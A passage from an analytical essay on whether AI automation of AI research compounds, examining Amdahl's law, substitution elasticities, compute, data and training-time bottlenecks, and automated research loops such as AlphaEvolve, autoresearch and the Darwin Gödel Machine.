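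The model also estimates the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it. If they build extra tools because agents make it easy or fun, the estimate is wrong. One reader who builds software with agents replied that they now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. A range of 1.6 to 2.8 seems fairer, since the model removes most of the uncertainty about substitution but leaves the uncertainty about what the code is worth. Research also needs computing power, so by a rule of thumb Kwa cites, an uplift of 2.83 makes AI research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast.

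### Anthropic's argument about direction-setting

Anthropic claims that acceleration would compound even if Claude lacked good research taste, based on its view of how AI usually advances. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. People would then spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

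If direction-setting is 5% of the work, someone who used to spend 5% of the week on it can direct 20 times as much research by spending the whole week on it. Twenty is also the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law, so the simplest form of Anthropic's argument is an optimistic reading of that law. If Claude does the other 95% ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 6.9 times. Another tenfold improvement in Claude's speed raises it to 16.8, and a third raises it only to 19.6. The first improvement multiplies research output by almost seven and the third by less than 1.2, so the gains shrink instead of compounding.

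The loop could still accelerate for a while before this happens. Suppose its gain would be 1.5 if AI did every step. If people still do 5% of the work, the gain drops below one when the speed-up reaches about 6.7, a third of the cap. After that, progress would again depend on outside inputs, though it would still be much faster than before.

These figures are far more favourable if extra experiments can partly substitute for human decisions. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the cap rises from 20 to 400, and the loop gain stays above one until the speed-up reaches about 44. A laboratory can run more experiments for each decision, so a person's choice of direction yields more than it used to. Nobody has measured this elasticity for direction-setting, and it could well be lower than the elasticity between coding and other work, because extra experiments are little help to someone who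 has chosen the wrong problem.

Anthropic has a good case for a large speed-up and a weaker one for compounding. Even the large speed-up depends on the single-digit figure, which the company doesn't support with a measurement and which leaves out the work of checking results. If directing and checking together made up 20% of the original work, the strict cap on the speed-up would be five times. But Anthropic also thinks models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked, which would shrink the human share. If that share fell to 1% of the original work, the strict cap would be 100 times, and the acceleration could continue for much longer.

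### The bet against Amdahl's law

The law's requirements are far stricter for the speed-ups in the hundreds or thousands that some forecasters expect. *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, starts its later stages from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all of a company's research engineering better and much faster than its best engineer. The forecast estimates that, without AI help or additional computing power, getting from there to a superhuman AI researcher would take about 3.4 years. Reaching a vastly better researcher would take 19 more years, and reaching an AI much better than people at every cognitive task another 95. The forecast fits all this into a few years by assuming that AI speeds up research 5-fold at the superhuman coder stage, then 25-fold, 250-fold and 2,000-fold at the next three milestones.

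The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate almost everything. Under Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if at most 1/2,000 of the work, or about an hour in a working year, stays at its old pace. Building a model also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. The essay adds that engineers often run into the law's limit when they try to make a system just twice as fast.

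*AI 2027* had anticipated the objection with the example of an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, when carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Saving time on choosing could at most double the pace of research, but choosing much better experiments as well could more than double it. The example is sound, because Amdahl's law applies to the time needed for a fixed set of tasks, and better choices reduce the number of tasks needed. The essay's reply is that progress isn't simply the product of progress in each activity. AI will also probably become good at carrying out experiments before it becomes good at choosing them, so the gain from better choices may come late.

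Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied more effectively in the comments that the milestones in *AI 2027* refer to an AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman AI researcher is therefore by definition at least as good as people at any task that would otherwise hold up the research. The essay's author offered a counterexample with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave no real help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work would not speed up, which would cap the overall speed-up at 100 times. Greenblatt answered that an AI merely as good as people at those ten could still do them 30 times as fast, which raises the cap to 3,000 times. Any remaining limit would have to come from something like computing power.

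The author accepted that the objection had come mostly from misreading the milestones. The remaining dispute was over how long it would take to build an AI with no serious weaknesses. Greenblatt thought the forecast's speed-ups were too high and its estimates of how long the work would take without AI help were somewhat too long.

This settles the argument for AI that can do every step, but not for a laboratory where people still do some of them. Even many fast agents can't make up for poor choices of experiment if none of them can choose well. The relevant milestone is the superhuman coder, which covers only engineering. If engineering is half the work and the AI does it 30 times as fast, as the definition requires, the strict law gives a speed-up of 1.9, while an elasticity of 1 gives 5.5. The forecast's figure of 5 is therefore reasonable only if engineering can largely make up for a shortage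 of judgement.

### SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies to estimate how much full automation would speed up research. Each company can use the same total amount of computing, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
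| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Mixed, as at a frontier company that hired quickly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single year at a company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. SlowCorp is roughly the reverse, with slower, fewer and worse researchers than NormalCorp. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. If these changes slow progress that much, the opposite changes should speed it up by a similar amount. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least roughly 10 times as fast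 as NormalCorp, with 20 as a best guess.

To allow for duplicated work, the comparison uses a 5-fold cut in staff but a 50-fold increase. In Jones's notation, these changes have effects of about the same size if λ is 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger ones.

Adding labor to NormalCorp might help less than removing it would hurt, because NormalCorp already has a sensible balance between staff and computing power. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and remained useful throughout. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people and do AI research with the same computing power. Human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp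 to these aliens. Unless there is a specific reason to think that the benefits of faster thinking run out at human speed, the next increase in speed should bring a similar gain.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp does badly partly because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and can't finish a normal large training run in a week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated many of its experiments and arranged its training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody has a good intuition for how much slower. Another reader expected a thousand AI research groups to find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a factor of 10 more likely than 20.

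The objection about adapted methods is the most damaging, because it undermines the intuition behind the factor of 10. The comparison is still useful against anyone who thinks slower researchers would be a disaster but faster ones would make no difference. For a laboratory that keeps its human steps, though, an overall speed-up of 20 is too high even if Greenblatt's guess is right. If people still did 5% of the original work at their usual speed and AI did the rest 20 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 10.

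### How the bottleneck moves

Faster work at one step can overload the next, but the calculations so far treat the slow steps as known in advance. If a team spends 10% of its time reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take 80% of its time. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its staff produce more code.

Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review, and Claude now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of these, so the automated reviewer does improve on human review alone. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, and the test didn't measure how many bugs human reviewers catch that Claude would miss. The result is therefore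 weak evidence that a laboratory could do without human review.

If review gets faster, the next bottleneck may be choosing what to pursue. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can follow up. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, told R&D World that the constraint is moving from running experiments to choosing them, because an AI can generate thousands of research ideas and a laboratory can't test them all.

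The broadest evidence comes from other sciences. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent checking AI output and a shift towards safer research questions. Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

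These are scientists' own estimates, and they apply only partly to AI research. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow, but an AI researcher's experiments are programs that agents can start and monitor themselves, so physical testing should hold back AI research less. The need for checking is harder to avoid. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

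In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. When exploring new directions, they often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Choosing a problem is therefore already partly automated in some cases. A laboratory that uses Amdahl's law to estimate its speed-up will overestimate the human share of the work if it counts this step as wholly human, and will overlook the time people spend checking the answers if it counts the step as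 automated.

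## How computing power, data and training time limit the loop

A laboratory with no human steps would still need chips, data and time. It would need chips for training, experiments and inference, which means running finished models, including the agents that do the research. People call a shortage of chips for any of these uses a "compute bottleneck", but each shortage affects the loop differently.

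### More ideas than chips

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and its researchers already propose 100 sensible ones. If AI gives it ten times as much research labour, it will have 1,000 proposals but can still run only 100. The extra labour helps only if it makes those 100 better chosen or better designed.

How far that can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between thinking and experiments. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when thinking becomes more plentiful but the number of experiments stays fixed. It uses the standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs.

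| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much thinking | 1,000 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

As with the human steps, research effort has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below one. In that case, the loop gain falls towards zero as thinking becomes plentiful.

Cunningham (2025) argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that the value of extra thinking depends on how much structure a problem has. If the quality of every possible design were an independent random draw, a researcher could learn nothing about an untested design from past results, and no amount of thought could replace a test. If similar designs perform similarly, a careful researcher can rule out many of them without testing. AI research has some of this structure, because researchers can often use small models to predict how larger ones will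 behave.

Experiments use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went mainly to experiments, but also to synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI based this breakdown on reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. The breakdown shows that OpenAI values experiments, but it doesn't show that more thinking couldn't replace them, because a company would also run many experiments if chips were a cheap substitute for researchers' time.

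### What companies did when chips got cheaper

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from companies' past choices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. Companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher if the two are good substitutes, but hardly any more if they are strict complements.

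Whitfill and Wu compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. When wages rose by 1% relative to compute prices, companies used about 2.58% more research compute per employee. An elasticity of 2.58 would let abundant AI labour make up for scarce chips.

But a realistic experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow, so ten times the compute may not allow ten times as many useful experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many near-frontier experiments a company had enough compute to run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't make more of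 these experiments possible either, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier model equally.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's split implies that research used nine times as much compute as training, although it counts only final runs as training. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio never changed. If it did change, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant.

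The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They call the results qualitatively similar, but in their theory the conclusion changes when the value drops below 1. Software alone can then produce an explosion only if human researchers could already have produced one without AI.

The elasticity may also change as AI labour grows far beyond anything in the data. Whitfill suggested in a forum discussion that if the elasticity falls, progress could accelerate rapidly for a while and then slow down. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a similar argument from Epoch AI, which said it knew of no good estimate of how soon this would happen.

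A shortage of experiments therefore slows the loop, and would eventually stop the acceleration if thinking and experiments are complements. Progress would continue, because the laboratory could still run its 100 experiments a week. The 2026 evidence that this shortage already limits research is indirect. Agents and experiments use the same research compute, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share going to internal coding agents shows that it will give up some experiments for more AI labour. The total supply of compute is also still growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

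### Chips to run the AI researchers

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines the shortage of inference compute. Standard models add all researchers into a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does per chip on those tasks).

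With a fixed number of chips, gains in AI capability or efficiency alone can't sustain the acceleration. As AI becomes capable of more tasks, the same computing power has to be divided among them. Greater efficiency supplies more labour for the tasks AI can already do, until the tasks that still need people limit progress. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires the return on each to be above one, however high the return on the other.

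Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields slightly more than one doubling of the work that AI does per chip. In simulations that allow for these uncertainties, progress accelerates by itself 49% of the time, and efficiency has the lower return 80% of the time. Whether progress accelerates depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. It accelerates in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

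AI never does every task in this model, so people remain part of every accelerating loop, though their share of the tasks keeps shrinking. The model leaves out limits on experiments and training. If either limit is a serious constraint, the chance of acceleration with fixed chips is below 49%.

### Algorithms that need larger computers

A shortage of training compute could be more damaging, because many past improvements in algorithms gave their full benefit only with more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers with modern components removed, and also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. Most of the individual components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefits didn't seem to grow with scale.

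The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the level of performance required, from about 8 times less compute at a modest level to 29 times less at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the computers of 2023 and estimate a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early Transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better set of rules for balancing model size against training data, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct.

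If that pattern holds, algorithmic progress would slow when compute stopped growing, because existing methods would no longer become more valuable with each larger model. New methods would also be harder to recognise, since one that greatly improves large models may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Researchers therefore can't safely replace every large experiment with a small one, which makes the shortage of experiments worse.

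Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

capability = min(algorithms, training compute) × training compute

If the algorithms and training compute are both rated 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until the laboratory gets more training compute. Until then, the loop gain is zero, however good the AI researchers are.

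They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. Researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply of chips. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

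Progress at a fixed scale can be fast when people aim for it. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 records after May 2024, a 32-fold improvement in about two years with no increase in scale. Some of the improvement came from faster software rather than better learning methods, and entrants had to satisfy only one narrow test.

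Gundlach and colleagues studied a period when compute was growing, so they can't rule out that researchers would redirect their search if that growth stopped. They also extrapolate a long way, since none of the models in their scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and they exclude advances after 2023, such as the growth of reinforcement learning. A complete halt in compute growth would probably slow the loop severely, but it would stop the loop only if researchers failed to redirect their search.

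Training compute was still growing in 2026, though there were signs of strain. Epoch AI says that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that continued scaling would require an even faster buildout, which would take "dramatic economic changes". Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with one year's spending. The supply of compute is therefore more likely to limit the loop in the next few years than now.

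### Growth spurts

AI can also run out of useful work on one part of training while the rest stays slow. In the earlier example of a 100-hour training run, AI could speed up only one of two 50-hour processes. If the compute costs of the two processes add, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two parts as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

At first, making the second process 1% more efficient makes the whole run about 0.5% more efficient. A loop that started with a gain of 2 would have a gain of 1 once the process was three times as fast, when the whole run still took 67 hours. Once the process is ten times as fast, it takes 5 of the run's 55 hours. Another 1% improvement then raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, and the loop's gain would be 0.36.

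The rapid growth would end at that point. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and least with those that take many, such as designing new architectures.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms, made an important program in Gemini's training 23% faster, but according to Whitfill and Wu, its advances cut training time by only 1%. If that saving came entirely from the faster program, the program had taken up roughly 5% of training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

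A low ceiling can end a spurt even when one process accounts for most of the cost. The kernels in the earlier example start at 50% of their maximum efficiency, so their efficiency can double only once. If they reach 90%, further work can improve them by at most another 11%. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much more room. A ceiling on one component stops the loop through that component, but the whole loop stops only if the other components also have ceilings or AI can't improve them.

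### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty compare research agents to robots picking apples. The robots are cheap and fast but can reach only the lower part of the tree, while people can reach all of it. The fraction of apples left is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the fraction of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. If λ is 0.4 and people do nothing, unlimited spending on agents still leaves 60% of the apples on the tree. Two agents find fewer than twice as many apples as one because they compete for the same low apples.

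In this model, each new AI agent, pictured as a taller robot picking apples, produces a single jump in progress, after which people carry on at their old proportional rate. Most economic models instead predict that better AI will make research permanently faster. For the jumps to grow without human help, enough apples must lie just above the robots' current reach. If picking 20 apples leads to a new robot that can reach 25 more, each harvest is larger than the last for as long as that ratio holds. If the new robot can reach only 15 more, the harvests shrink.

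Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, offers relatively few easy improvements. Testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of time and money, so agents can't try everything. The two expect more easy improvements in prompting and in the software around a model, where trials take little time or money.

The speedrun is consistent with this pattern. People contributed Muon, a new training method that cut the training time by 21% and was later used to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and saved about 1% each. METR's agents worked on the same kind of problem, and their progress stalled after a few thousand dollars per run. Based on contributors' estimates, human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its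 returns diminished much more slowly than the agents' did.

This is the clearest 2026 evidence that one of these limits constrains the loop, but it comes from models released by the middle of the year, and the theory predicts that stronger models will make harder discoveries. It also leaves out agents that help people work faster, and human discoveries that create new work for agents. Diminishing returns of this kind stop the loop within one generation of models but only delay it across generations, unless harder discoveries are also scarcer.

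### Whether data is the real source of progress

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". According to Cunningham and colleagues, his argument covers both better filtering of pretraining text and the large sums spent on data for later training. If Millidge is right, better data accounts for much of the apparent progress in algorithms, so agents that only improve code will contribute less than the efficiency figures suggest.

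The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data did not produce most of the efficiency gain in pretraining up to 2023. They accounted for a 3,360-fold gain without counting better data, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained in the earlier estimate of 22,000. Even if better data explained all of that factor, it would make up only about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Millidge could still be right about more recent models, since these results exclude the later stages of training.

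Another reply is that the loop itself relieves the shortage, because better algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in a 2024 study that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting" in this way.

AI can also produce some of the data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that laboratories may be able to keep using AI to expand the supply of data for later training. The laboratory employee who used internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments was already doing this. Producing data with AI works best when a program can grade the answers. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks without a clear way to rate the results. The available data also lacks some kinds of knowledge, especially knowledge that people can't easily put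 into words.

A data shortage would probably slow the loop and make it uneven, with faster progress in programming than in research taste. It could stop progress on skills that nobody can grade. It is unclear whether a shortage is limiting the loop in 2026, partly because there are hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data.

### How long each turn takes

These limits all concern how much each turn of the loop achieves. Ord shows that the length of a turn, called the generation time, separately determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where capability becomes infinite by a definite date.

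The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps, because somebody has to build and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Each step adds a finite amount, and if each takes three months, a laboratory can complete only finitely many by any given date. Even if capability squared itself at every step, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at any given date.

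An asymptote therefore requires turns that shorten towards zero quickly. If the first turn takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into a year. If they take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the nth turn taking 6/n months, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. By Ord's theorem, growth reaches an asymptote exactly when the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Improvements of the same size each turn are enough to meet the second condition.

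Generation time almost certainly has a minimum in practice. If each turn improves capability by a fixed percentage, reaching that minimum ends the acceleration but not the growth. Suppose each turn improves capability by 10%. With six-month turns, capability grows 21% a year. If the laboratory gradually shortens its turns to a minimum of one week, growth accelerates until capability is rising about 142-fold a year, then continues at that rate. Ord considers this sequence plausible, followed by a final phase in which capability approaches a ceiling.

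Burtsev shows that with a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead in capability can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, no matter how much research the laboratory does in the meantime.

In Ord's examples, a turn of the loop takes seconds for changes to a scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines. A new debugging tool might take a few days to test and distribute to colleagues.

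The quick loops can't simply replace the slow ones, because they change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may improve several times in an hour, but it will probably run out of useful changes without a better model. Over a year, one pretraining improvement could easily matter more than hundreds of improvements to tools.

Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which lengthens any turn of the loop that includes pretraining. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs won't make economic sense. Laboratories could choose shorter runs. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a laboratory that trains a model in three months could train a much better one in the same time, or an equally good one in nine days. Forethought's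 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that training time will slow progress but that there are plausible workarounds.

Human review slows the loop when, for example, people read code before merging it, interpret results before choosing the next experiment, approve large training runs or assess a finished model before its release. How much it matters depends on how long the rest of each turn of the loop takes. In an automated search with five-minute experiments, waiting a day for someone to approve each change would make every turn nearly 300 times as long. A week of review after a three-month training run adds about 8%. But if better algorithms cut that run to nine days, the same week would make the turn almost 80% longer, and the laboratory would have a much stronger incentive to skip the review.

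## Small research loops that run without people

Some research loops already run without human review between attempts. A person chooses a goal and writes a program that scores each attempt. AI then proposes a change, runs it, reads the score and tries again, often for days. The loop is closed but bounded, because the AI can't choose a different goal. It matters to the larger cycle only if its gains are big enough to notice and end up in a later frontier model.

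### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, has met the second condition, since it sped up the training of the Gemini models that power it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how an engineer supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers.

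From then on, AlphaEvolve runs without people. It picks an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model proposes an edit to particular lines. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the evaluation function and stores the new program with its score, so that later attempts can build on it. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one idea. AlphaEvolve runs small, easy tests on new programs first, and only the promising ones go on to tests that need more computing. It needs thousands of proposals where its predecessor needed millions, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single program.

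AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel for multiplying large matrices, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) attributes the speedup to a better way of dividing the multiplication into smaller pieces. It also reports a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power and a simpler circuit for an upcoming generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

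These gains did feed back into the system that produced them. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger underlying models. But the feedback is small. With the slope of 6.5 from the earlier calibration, a 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. About 15 such gains would match the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

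A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days, the agent found better rules for deciding which data to drop from fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini, so the 1% from 2025 remains the best public measure of AlphaEvolve's effect on its own models. Klarna's gain was much larger, probably because its code had more room for improvement.

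The search runs without people, but setting it up can take them a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

### Autoresearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a minimal loop for improving the training of a language model. According to *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), an agent edits the training code, trains a model for a fixed time, checks the result, keeps or discards the edit and records what happened. The loop runs unattended overnight.

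*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reuses the test, running each experiment for five minutes on one H100 chip, which allows nearly 100 experiments in eight hours. The score is the number of bits used to encode each byte of text the model hasn't seen, so a lower score means better predictions. Because the time is fixed, an agent can improve the score with faster code, which lets the model train on more text, or with a method that learns more from the same text.

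In *AutoScientists* (2026), another team's agents started from the autoresearch baseline of 0.998 and reached 0.978 after 75 experiments, an improvement of about 2%. It is not publicly known whether any change found this way has reached a frontier model. A five-minute test also favours changes that help a small model early in training.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, is more recursive, because the agent rewrites the code it uses to make changes. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would alter itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with coding tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

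The system starts with one simple coding agent. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. Later rounds usually start from high-scoring versions with few descendants, but any archived version can be a starting point, because a mediocre one may lead to a much better one several steps later.

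After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself better editing tools and ways to review its own work. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and that version did worse. This suggests that the agent had become better at improving agents as well as at fixing bugs.

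None of this gain went into a frontier model, since the underlying Claude model stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues left retraining it to future work because of the cost. They also fixed the rules for choosing which version to modify. Later systems loosen this restriction, including Hyperagents, cited in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which can also modify its own procedure for making modifications. Ordinary model development has since surpassed the original result, with Anthropic reporting that models have saturated SWE-bench.

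### From 52 times as fast to 1.5% faster

Anthropic runs a loop of this kind as a standard test, in which each new Claude model speeds up a small training program. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real training speed-up, because the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The result is good evidence that newer models are much better at this task than older ones, but it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week or how much Claude could improve code that experts have already optimised.

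In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on code of that kind. It gave six models the 78th record-setting program from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. After nearly two years of competition, that program took 85.56 seconds. Each run had five days and a budget of up to $10,000, including the cost of chips. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

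METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The horizon therefore depends on METR's rough figure of $2,500, or about 16 hours of work, for each 1% improvement a person makes. The table shows how much the results change under other assumptions.

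| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The exact horizons are therefore not very reliable, but the improvement is small whatever the human estimate. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks its agents used chips wastefully. A cheaper set-up would save money but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speed-up.

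The two tests used different models, but most of the gap between 52 times and 1.5% probably comes from the starting code. A frontier laboratory's main training program is more like the speedrun, because experts have worked on it for years. Its newer or neglected programs may be more like Anthropic's test.

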